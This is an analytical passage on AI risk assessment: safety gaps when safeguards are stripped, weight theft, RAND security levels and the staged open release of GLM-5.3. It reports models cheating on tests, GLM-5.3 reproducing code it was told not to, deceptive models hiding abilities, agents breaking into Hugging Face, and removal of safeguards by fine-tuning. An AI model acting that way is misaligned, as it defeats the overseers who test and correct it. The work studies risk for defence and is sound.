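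Some of the findings apply only to models of that generation. Extra computing power at the time of use did little for gpt-oss, but AISI found that newer models gain much more from it. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Two scores for one model

The gpt-oss study concerned one model. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at FAR.AI, measured how much difference safeguards make across models of different sizes. They define the *safety gap* as the difference between a model's effective dangerous capability without safeguards and with them, and they estimate that capability as

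accuracy × compliance

*Accuracy* is the share of multiple-choice questions about weapons-relevant knowledge that the model answers correctly. These questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. *Compliance* is the share of openly dangerous requests the model goes along with.

The tests covered Meta's Llama-3 models, which have from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests. With the safeguards removed, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the safety training had made the models refuse requests but had not removed the underlying knowledge. On biology, accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to 85% for the largest.

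Assuming both models comply 95% of the time without safeguards, their scores are about 0.52 and 0.81. With safeguards, most of the models stayed below 0.05 regardless of size. So the gap grows with scale, mainly because larger models know more. To someone who tested only the released versions, larger models would seem no more dangerous than smaller ones.

The exact figures are less reliable than the pattern. Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25%, so the small model's 55% overstates how much it knows. The scores without safeguards would also be too high if models do worse on real weapons questions than on the harmless substitutes, which they might. Dombrowski and colleagues studied two model families with fairly simple safeguards, so their results may not apply to models whose developers have tried to make the safeguards survive modification.

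A related group at FAR.AI had already argued that developers should publish both results. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. The result without safeguards is what the worst-use test needs, while the result with them is closer to the planned-deployment test. Bowen and colleagues set out what follows from each combination:

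| | Reliably refuses dangerous requests | Often complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities without safeguards** | Probably safe to host or to release openly | May be safe to deploy, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, stronger model |
| **Dangerous abilities without safeguards** | May be safe to host with restrictions; the developer must protect the weights | No deployment until the safeguards improve |

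They tried this on four models of the time, using multiple-choice chemistry questions to estimate ability and 39 dangerous requests to measure compliance. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70 to 75% on ability, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, and the others with 10 to 15%. If the highest acceptable ability score is 60%, o1 should be offered only through a restricted service, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any deployment, and the other two might be safe even as open models. If the cut-off is 80%, all four might be suitable for deployment. Bowen and colleagues meant this as an illustration, and it shows how much the conclusions depend on the cut-off someone chooses.

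A developer has reason to measure both what a model can do without safeguards and how often it refuses, even when one of these results is enough to argue that the model is safe. Bowen and colleagues argue that if a model can't do anything dangerous, the developer can still learn from its refusal rate whether the safeguards will be good enough for a later model that is dangerous. A developer with excellent filters still needs to test the model without them to decide how heavily to guard the weights.

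Governments now compare some models with their safeguards off. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Chinese model whose weights were about to become public. The trade site TechInformed reported that the agencies had switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed American models used for comparison. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. With the safeguards on, the closed models might have looked much less capable than they were.

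### Abilities that testers miss

The most obvious objection to the worst-use test is that nobody can measure the worst a model can do. A tester who finds no dangerous ability may have used the wrong method or stopped too soon. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". The problem would be worse with a model that hides its abilities, and Bowen and colleagues accept that testers may learn little about deceptive models from ability tests alone.

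Testers can narrow the uncertainty by raising the number of attempts and steps until scores level off. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) recommends doing this and showing that the scores have leveled off. This is a sensible minimum, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that a score can level off because of how testers set up the task, and that other tools might push it higher.

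Scores can also be too high, so an assessor who reads every score as a lower bound will sometimes overrate a model. AISI has found that models sometimes cheat in tests, for instance by looking up existing solutions online. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained answers to their hacking challenges.

A verdict that is right when it is made can also be wrong a year later, because somebody has invented a better way to use the same model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure the size of such improvements. They took results from other researchers' papers and worked out how much more computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same gain. If a model trained with computing power *C* performs, after an improvement, like an unimproved model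 trained with *C′*, the size of the improvement is *C′/C*.

A 2023 study of ways to improve models after training found that most produced gains on the relevant tests equivalent to using more than 5 times the training compute, and some more than 20 times. Adapting the model typically cost less than 1% of the original training. In one case, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools outperformed GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. These gains are often limited to certain tasks. Developers also now build many of the same techniques into their models before release, so there may be less left for others to add. Still, a small group that could never afford to train the model can afford improvements of this kind.

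Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", where protective measures start below the level of ability known to be dangerous. If models become dangerous at a training cost of *C*, a buffer of 5 would mean treating any model above *C*/5 as dangerous. If two improvements were each worth a fivefold increase in training cost and their effects multiplied fully, the buffer would have to be 25. They don't know how far improvements combine, so it is hard to say how large the buffer should be.

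*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses data from many existing models to estimate the high end of the performance that further training achieves for a given amount of computing power used in the original training. An assessor could use the gap between a model's current score and this estimate as a margin, instead of guessing one. The gap varies by task, so a margin for mathematics may be wrong for hacking.

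The margin also has to hold for as long as people rely on the verdict. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to estimate an upper limit on the abilities OpenAI might reach over the following six months. Six months may be enough for a model that its developer can retest and withdraw, but if copies can't be recalled, the margin has to cover improvements for as long as people might use them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a policy in which one developer promises to account for the tools "in the current ecosystem" that an attacker might use. That is reasonable for the day of release, but it leaves out tools that appear later.

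### Whether the test is too strict

Each of these corrections makes a model look more dangerous. If the test assumes a rich attacker, a long period, a low minimum probability and a wide margin, almost any capable general model may fail it. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that people can misuse any model then seems to apply, because a test that every model fails can't help anyone choose between them.

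The test concerns catastrophe, so a model can be open to misuse and still pass. The worst plausible use of a model that writes good phishing emails, for example, falls far short of an engineered pandemic. The gpt-oss study gave a negative result even with a strong attacker, which shows that models can pass, but that was in 2025, and more capable models may not. If most leading models do fail, I think the result would tell us about the models and wouldn't be a reason to fault the test. The test would still be more useful with several grades of harm than with a single threshold, because a developer could then match its security to the grade. Failing would mean that the weights need guarding, but people might still be allowed to use the model.

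The test also seems one-sided because it counts attackers and leaves out defenders. A model that can find a flaw for a criminal can also find it for a company that wants to fix it. AISI uses open models for some of its safety research, which it couldn't do without the weights. Zhang replies that an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender has to guard against every threat, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

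Benefits such as better research or cheaper software should be weighed against the estimated harm when deciding what to do with a model, but they don't belong in the estimate itself. Defences do, because they change how much harm an attacker can do. If hospitals have patched a flaw, a stolen model can't exploit it, however capable it is. An assessor should therefore estimate the harm in the world as it is, including the defences that would hold against every copy of the model and leaving out only the safeguards that the developer controls.

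The verdict applies only to the time it was made, because better tools can make an old model more dangerous and better defences can make it less so. Wallace and colleagues call for more investment in such defences, which are one of the few things that could improve a worst-use verdict after the weights are released. But an assessor can count only the defences that exist or will be ready in time, which rules out a vaccine factory due to open in three years if the attack could come next month.

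## Theft and leakage of the weights

The worst-use test assumes that an unrestricted copy of a model exists, regardless of how likely that is. If the developer keeps the weights private, that likelihood depends mostly on the developer's security. A hacker could steal the weights, an employee could leak them, and a misaligned model might try to copy them somewhere outside the developer's control.

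### What a thief gains and lacks

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) points out that a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to misuse it. One is enough computing power to run the model, and RAND put the cost of that at less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the models of the time. The other is the model's architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves. Training a model costs far more, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

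A thief can also train the model further, but doesn't get the developer's data centres, staff or next model. Somebody with a few rented servers can run far fewer copies than the developer can, which limits any attack that needs thousands of agents at once. Much of the knowledge needed to keep improving the model isn't in the weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that knowledge is spread across source code, documents, experiments and people's heads, though a spy can pick up some of it from a short conversation.

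These limits matter less if the thief is a government with its own data centres and researchers. They also matter less as models get better at AI research, because the stolen model can then do some of the work of the staff the thief lacks. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) mainly have this case in mind in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They expect that a company close to automating its own research will get more value from using a model for that research than from selling access to it, and that other states will badly want a copy.

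The safeguards that run on the developer's machines don't apply to a stolen copy of the weights, and the developer can't close the thief's account or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. The copy keeps its refusal training, any misaligned tendencies, and the gaps in its knowledge left by filtering the training data. A capable thief can train out the refusals and supply the missing documents, although someone who only wants free use of a good model may not bother.

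### Access to a model and possession of its weights

The worst-use test assumes an unrestricted copy of the model. Stealing the weights creates such a copy, which the thief can use for as long as they like. A stolen password gives access only until the owner notices and changes it, though news reports can make the two thefts sound alike.

Two cases reported in 2026 involved access to models without possession of their weights. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over other people's exposed models, then used those models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of using distillation to extract abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and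 Grok. Distillation requires a model's outputs but not its weights.

In older cases, the weights themselves leaked. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. A language model from Meta appeared online in 2023, and in January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. RAND calls this kind of leak irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

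A theft by an intelligence service would probably look different, because the service would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. National security experts told RAND that victims and governments had never disclosed the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks the experts knew of. Most intrusions by advanced groups also go undetected for years. A year without an announced theft is therefore only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model.

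### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, bugged hardware and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels based on the type of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Multi-factor login, access logs, commercial security products |
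| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
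| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to the outside world, eight independent layers |

Limits on how fast data can leave the building work by exploiting the size of frontier models, which take up terabytes. If a model is 2 terabytes and the outgoing connection carries one megabyte per second, a thief needs about 23 days to send it out, and the security team has that long to notice. But the model's answers to customers have to leave the building too. Some of RAND's experts thought a developer could set such limits without much harm to legitimate use, while others thought they would be both ineffective and very costly.

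The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. One view was that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Another was that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. At least the higher levels therefore summarize divided opinion, and a company that follows every SL4 measure might still lose its weights to an attacker that SL4 is meant to stop.

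### How close developers are to SL5

In the talk *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, Lisa Thiergart notes that developers don't publish the security level they have reached. Thiergart adds that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which would fall short even of SL2, though companies are likely to move them into data centres.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the standard as partly meant to stop people from stealing the weights. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led a later rewrite of the company's safety policy, says that staff differed on whether this included protecting the weights from technically skilled employees with authorised access. He thinks Anthropic probably meets the weaker reading of the standard, and that the stricter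 one was unrealistic in the time available. Since RAND's SL3 covers insiders, this suggests that Anthropic was still short of SL3 in at least one important respect.

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic quoted this in February 2026 when explaining why one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching abilities that would call for state-proof security within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to have that security by then without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work to a similar degree.

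Thiergart and colleagues are more hopeful. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Their draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would sit in sealed-off enclaves inside a network with no outside connections, and only approved and signed code could run there. Companies would have to begin now on the parts that take years, such as buildings and new chips. The draft leaves some large questions open, including whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, and whether training across several sites is practical if large transfers between them must be made on physical disks.

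Anthropic has tried out parts of this. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it had built prototype environments to see how much extreme security would slow its work, and planned to run some models in isolation soon. It had put little effort into the physical security that isolation would also require. The roadmap also says that AI might be able to automate the work of top research teams as early as 2027, at least a year before the earliest date Thiergart and colleagues are aiming for.

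Attackers are also improving, partly because of AI. RAND's SL5 includes protection equivalent to that for top-secret information, but it isn't clear how strong that protection now is. In June 2026 an official said that a Mythos model had found flaws in classified US systems, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had earlier said that it broke into almost all of them within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. The agency declined to comment, and neither statement specifies how much access the testers started with. If Warner is roughly right, copying the government's existing protections won't be enough to protect the weights. The tests also help defenders by showing them which flaws to fix.

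### From a monthly risk to a verdict

RAND's experts judged how likely a single operation was to succeed, but a developer has to protect its weights for as long as they are worth stealing. Suppose, with an invented figure, that somebody has a 3% chance of stealing them in any given month. The developer gets through one month safely with probability 0.97, and through *n* months with probability 0.97ⁿ. So

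P(at least one theft in *n* months) = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

This is about 31% after 12 months and 52% after 24. Other monthly figures give very different results:

| Chance of theft per month | Within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 11% |
| 1% | 11% | 21% |
| 3% | 31% | 52% |
| 10% | 72% | 92% |

The calculation assumes that the monthly chance of theft stays the same and that a month without a theft is no evidence about the next one. Neither assumption is quite right. The chance will rise if a state makes stealing the model a priority, and fall if security improves. We also don't know the true chance, so a month without a theft is some evidence that it is low. If the monthly chance is equally likely to be zero or 6%, the average is still 3%, but the chance of a theft within two years falls from 52% to 39%, because there is an even chance that no theft will ever happen.

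The calculation also covers only one developer. If four companies have similarly dangerous models and each independently faces a 3% monthly risk, the chance that at least one of them loses its weights within a year is about 77%.

The *exposure lag* is the time between a developer having a model and somebody else having an unrestricted copy or equivalent. If the chance of theft is 3% a month, theft alone would give a median lag of about 23 months. By then the model may be well behind the frontier, and rivals may have built equivalents.

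The probability of theft connects the two tests. Ignoring the small chance that both kinds of disaster happen,

total risk ≈ risk from the planned deployment + P(theft) × P(catastrophe, given theft)

Suppose that a model's planned deployment carries a 1% risk of catastrophe over two years, and that a stolen copy would eventually cause one 20% of the time. With a 52% chance of theft, the total risk is about 11%, nearly all of it from the stolen copy. If better security cuts the monthly chance of theft to 0.5%, the total falls to about 3%. The planned-deployment test gives 1% in both cases. It comes close to the total only if theft is very unlikely or a stolen copy would do little harm. As theft becomes more likely, the total depends more on the worst-use estimate.

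### Which thieves should count

The 20% in that example depends on who steals the model. A criminal might sell it, an activist might publish it for everyone, and an intelligence service would probably keep it secret for its own use.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the thieves a developer should guard against depend on the danger the model poses. For models that could help someone with a basic scientific education make a known type of biological or chemical weapon, version 3.4 recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. This is reasonable because a state that can defeat strong security probably doesn't need a chatbot's help with a known weapon. For models that could help experts design new weapons, or automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends security roughly at SL4, with the exact level depending on the strongest plausible attackers outside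 a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their weights.

These are recommendations for every developer rather than promises by Anthropic. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's own commitments used to include SL4, and that the only protections it still promises regardless of what its competitors do are the existing ASL-3 ones.

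The exemption for members of a safety regime makes sense if the aim is to prevent catastrophe rather than to protect trade secrets. If one well-supervised company steals from another, the copy is still protected by similar safeguards. But a company that steals in secret has shown that it will break rules, and it may also hide the stolen model from inspectors. A second copy also gives other thieves another target. Until a credible regime exists, the exemption covers no one, so the strongest plausible attacker is a leading state.

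Insiders are harder to classify because some can use less restricted internal versions of a model to do harm without stealing anything. For models that can automate top-level research, Anthropic recommends controls that would hold even against a malicious chief executive. A developer that only monitors for large file transfers out of the company would miss this misuse.

Some people would assume that a capable state will steal any frontier model it wants, because no developer has shown that it can stop a top-priority operation, and the victim might not find out for years. This assumption would not make every frontier model count as dangerous, as the usual objection claims, because the harm a thief could do still depends on the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss, for example, stayed below the company's High level even in a skilled attacker's hands.

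A better objection is that assuming theft gives developers no credit for security. A company at SL4 would get the same verdict as one that leaves weights on laptops. If no available security could improve the verdict, that may also distort the assessment. Karnofsky says that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, because the required security was out of reach. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to find that models fell below those thresholds, but did not believe the company had made any unreasonable calls.

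It is better to estimate the probability of state theft, and to set it high for models that a state would make a top priority. This still rewards good security, and also counts measures that reduce the number of attempts. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what mattered most for AI security. A government strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, ahead of every technical defence. Some of the authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but those companies cannot sell deterrence. Deterrence might also work sooner than SL5, since a government can threaten retaliation without waiting for new chips or buildings. The threat is credible only if the government can detect a theft and identify who did it.

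## Open release of the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it gives everyone a copy, so the probability that an unrestricted copy exists becomes 1 and the exposure lag ends on the day of release. How likely someone is to steal the weights matters only if the developer keeps them private.

Zhang points out that once the weights are public, the developer cannot withdraw the model or monitor what people do with it. The planned deployment is therefore use by anyone, with any modification, for as long as copies survive, which is nearly what the worst-use test assumes.

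The two tests still summarise the harm differently. In the earlier invented example, the chances of at least 100, 10,000 and a million deaths were 20%, 2% and 0.2%, and ignoring anything less likely than 1% gave a worst plausible harm of 10,000 deaths. The planned-deployment test asks for the expected harm, which is at least

0.18 × 100 + 0.018 × 10,000 + 0.002 × 1,000,000 = 2,198 deaths

Over 90% of this comes from the million-death case, which the 1% cut-off excludes from the worst-use figure. So the planned-deployment test isn't always more lenient than the worst-use test. Both tests use the same estimates of what people would do with an unrestricted copy, so filters on the developer's own servers don't improve either result.

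Narrowing the plan to the uses the developer's licence allows wouldn't help with GLM-5.3, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the licence expressly lets people fine-tune the model and make derivatives. Even a strict licence would do little to deter someone planning a serious crime. Refusal training does a bit more, since the model as published will refuse some requests, but one person can remove the refusals and upload the result for everybody else.

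### A lower threshold for open models

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a method for deciding when open release is too dangerous. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, apply it only to open models near the frontier, and ask assessors to consider four things together:

| Dimension | What it covers | What open release changes |
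|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what oversight | Anyone can run it anywhere, often with no oversight |
| Threat source | Whoever or whatever could set off the harm, including attackers, human error and misalignment | More attackers have access, and modified versions may behave unpredictably |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without additional safeguards | Other people can train it to do more |
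| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from harm | Defenders get the model too |

A model crosses the danger threshold when the first three factors together exceed what the fourth can absorb. Tse and colleagues give no scale for combining the factors and call for a "holistic judgment", so two assessors could agree on all the facts and still reach different verdicts. They also measure resilience only at the time of release, although nobody can recall the weights if defences later get worse.

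Their main claim is that an open model crosses a given threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one. In effect, they apply the planned-deployment test to closed models, which they would assess as the provider intends to run them, with refusals and monitoring in place. They apply the worst-use test to open models, which they would assess by the most that a well-resourced group could get out of them through further training.

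If an attacker needs a model that scores 60 on some scale of ability, and a capable group can add 15 points through further training, then an open model that scores 45 on release is already dangerous. A closed model might score 65 and still be acceptable behind good filters. But an assessor who has already done the further training and measured 60 shouldn't also lower the threshold by 15 points, because that would count the training twice. The assessor would still have some reason to lower it, since more people can try to misuse an open model and nobody is watching them.

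The higher threshold for closed models depends on their staying closed. The weaker a company's security, the lower its threshold should be, because its weights are more likely to be stolen or leaked.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might use an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to the developer's. They point out that these groups help each other. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, which an ordinary user can then download. Their analysis improves on OpenAI's gpt-oss study, which left out a similar case.

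They also argue that the misuse risk from the largest open models comes mostly from well-resourced actors, who can afford to run them. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 750 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of roughly ten high-end AI chips. That is too much for most home computers. But a criminal can rent the chips, or find a company that already hosts the model and does little to check its customers. Tse and colleagues want hosting platforms to verify who their customers are and monitor use, which would help with misuse by people who rely on a hosted copy.

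The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the *green zone*, the developer can publish the weights, provided the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously retrained versions. In the *yellow zone*, the developer can release the model in stages or give access only to approved users. In the *red zone*, the developer suspends release until a new evaluation. Published weights can't be taken back, so if a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, other people have to deal with the consequences.

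A green verdict therefore means roughly that the model has passed the worst-use test. The yellow zone is harder to apply, because publishing the weights removes the identity checks and filters that can keep a yellow-zone risk tolerable indefinitely in a closed model. A model should move from yellow to green only if new tests show that it is less dangerous than it seemed, or if its own safeguards or the world's defences have improved, not just because a few weeks have passed.

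### Leaving out loss of control

Tse and colleagues cover misuse and accidents but leave out the risk of people losing control of an AI system, because they see "no substantial evidence" that open release makes this risk worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

The case for open release has some merit. The most capable models are closed, and the break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. Independent researchers can look for dangerous tendencies in an open model without the developer's permission.

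But a lack of evidence means less when nobody can collect it. OpenAI could review its own records after the Hugging Face incident, but someone running a downloaded model may keep none, or may not want to publish embarrassing ones. Tse and colleagues themselves stress that developers can't see how people use open models.

The plan also seems inconsistent with the rest of their framework. They list misalignment among the threat sources, adopt limits on loss of control from an earlier framework, and warn that a model could form a harmful intention in its reasoning while its answers look compliant.

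Tests of GLM-5.3 give a small example of the kind of problem they leave out. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to get the right answers. This is far from escaping human control, and it doesn't show that open models behave worse than closed ones.

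The more important difference is that such a flaw is harder to fix in an open model, even if it is no more common there. The developer of a closed model can retrain it and replace it for everyone, or pause it, as OpenAI did with one of its internal models. Z.ai can publish a corrected version of GLM-5.3, but it can't make anyone switch. Anyone who waits for evidence before counting this risk will also be getting that evidence from models that are already public.

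### Safeguards that survive modification

If safeguards could survive further training, a published model would no longer have to count as unrestricted. Researchers have mainly tried either to train the protection into a finished model or to keep a model from ever learning the dangerous material.

Protections added to a finished model have mostly been easy to remove. Tse and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to get the model itself to write the harmful examples that undo its refusal training. *Unlearning*, a method meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, tends to hide the knowledge instead. Researchers have defeated leading unlearning methods by training the model further on as few as ten examples unrelated to that knowledge.

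Some developers of these methods aim to make removing a safeguard nearly as expensive as training a new model. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which calls this work promising but difficult to make robust. Published results can also make a defence look more durable than it is, because it may resist the attacks its inventors tried but fail against slightly different ones.

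Filtering the training data has worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted this well for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. By the researchers' measure, their resistance was over ten times greater than that of existing protections added after training, and the models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

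It is a strong result against an attacker with little money, but it doesn't tell us much about a rich one. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so the largest of these attacks needed about

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations

A single high-end AI chip can do that in less than a day. An attacker with the seven-figure budget that OpenAI imagined in its gpt-oss study might find it harder to collect good data than to pay for the training. GLM-5.3 is also more than 100 times as large as the models in this experiment, and larger models may be better at working out what the filters removed.

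O'Brien and colleagues also confirmed that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. Filtering therefore hinders a novice, who doesn't know what to look for, more than an expert who has the right documents. Researchers don't yet know which training material produces which abilities, so a developer can't be sure what to remove.

Tse and colleagues describe a newer method, by Roland and colleagues at Anthropic, that separates selected abilities into modules during the original training. The developer can then publish the model without the dangerous modules. So far Roland's team has shown this only at small scale.

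Removing dangerous material from the training data suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove specialised documents about pathogens and still have a useful model, but the skills needed to attack software overlap heavily with those needed to write and repair it. A model can also gain these skills through practice. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the model's gains over GLM-5.2 to training done after the base model was finished. On ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can get in exploiting real software flaws, the score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai wrote that cyber ability had developed "faster than we expected".

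Filtering the base model's data more strictly might not have prevented this. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, less than two months before it announced the successor, so the starting point was already public. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training methods, but anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its score on release would have badly underestimated what a capable group could turn it into.

### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

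Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but didn't publish the weights at once. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company wanted two weeks to test the model and strengthen its safeguards because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled settings. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after the weights were published.

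Zhipu published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, two weeks later. According to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, the licence's one special condition is that organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. This does not restrict a small criminal group.

During those two weeks GLM-5.3 was effectively a closed model with vetted users, and an assessor who looked only at that stage could have judged the risk low. But the plan had always included publishing the weights, so the planned-deployment test should have covered the day the controls would end. The exposure lag for GLM-5.3 was two weeks, or less if someone stole the weights before then.

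Tse and colleagues present this release as an example of choosing the right channel at each stage, and say that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't say which zone the model was in. To be in the green zone, it would have to pose a broadly acceptable risk even with its safeguards removed, and later tests make this doubtful.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested the published model for Anthropic. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, reports that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for the restricted Claude Mythos Preview. Vonk puts the cost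 of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200.

Anthropic sells a closed competitor, so it has a commercial interest in making open models look dangerous, but Irregular's tests support the same conclusion. GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 simulated attacks on computer networks and completed three of them at least once, which Pogorelec reports was Irregular's strongest result for an open model. Z.ai also had some warning, because the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), had finished assessing GLM-5.2 in July and found that its safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

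Two weeks may have been long enough for Z.ai's partners to find and fix some flaws, but it was a short time to make safeguards durable, which researchers have not managed in years of work. Z.ai also gave the length of the delay in advance. For an evaluation to be able to stop the release, Z.ai would have needed to leave the release date open, or at least say publicly what result would lead it to postpone. The model card reports many benchmark scores but no safety results, so outsiders can't tell from it how close the decision to release was.

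The release wasn't entirely cautious either. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the main model was still being evaluated. By 2 September, noze counted about 441,000 downloads of Flash and 94,000 of the full model. Each download isn't necessarily a separate user, but with this many, nobody could realistically recall the copies.

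Z.ai has a reasonable defence. It disclosed the danger, delayed a valuable product, and gave defenders a head start, none of which the law seems to have required. Other open models were also improving, and Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that closed models had reached the same level half a year earlier. These points affect how much danger GLM-5.3 added, but not how capable an unrestricted copy is.

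### Research and defence with open models

Some alignment research is very hard to do without the weights. A researcher who uses a model through a company's service sees mostly its answers. With the weights, they can examine the calculations that produce those answers, change parts of the model, and see how its behaviour changes. Much of *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, is done this way. Independent researchers can also use the weights to check a developer's claims and repeat one another's experiments, even against the developer's wishes.

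Work on durable safeguards needs the same access, because researchers have to retrain a model to test whether its safeguards survive retraining. People outside the big laboratories would know much less about the dangers of releasing weights if they had no open models to study. The FAR.AI researchers, for example, used open models from Meta and Alibaba to measure the gap between models with and without their safeguards.

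This is a good reason to have capable open models, though not to publish every new one. Many methods can be developed on models that are already public, so the extra value of another release depends on what it lets researchers study for the first time. That value could be large if some forms of misalignment appear only in more capable models. In that case, developers could give vetted researchers access to the weights on secure machines, one of several intermediate options that Tse and colleagues say preserve many of the benefits of openness. But the developer would be choosing its own critics, so it would be better if somebody else did the vetting.

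Open weights also help defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on American frontier models kept them from helping, so it used GLM-5.2. People who judge a closed model by the attacks it prevents can easily miss the harm done when its filters can't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

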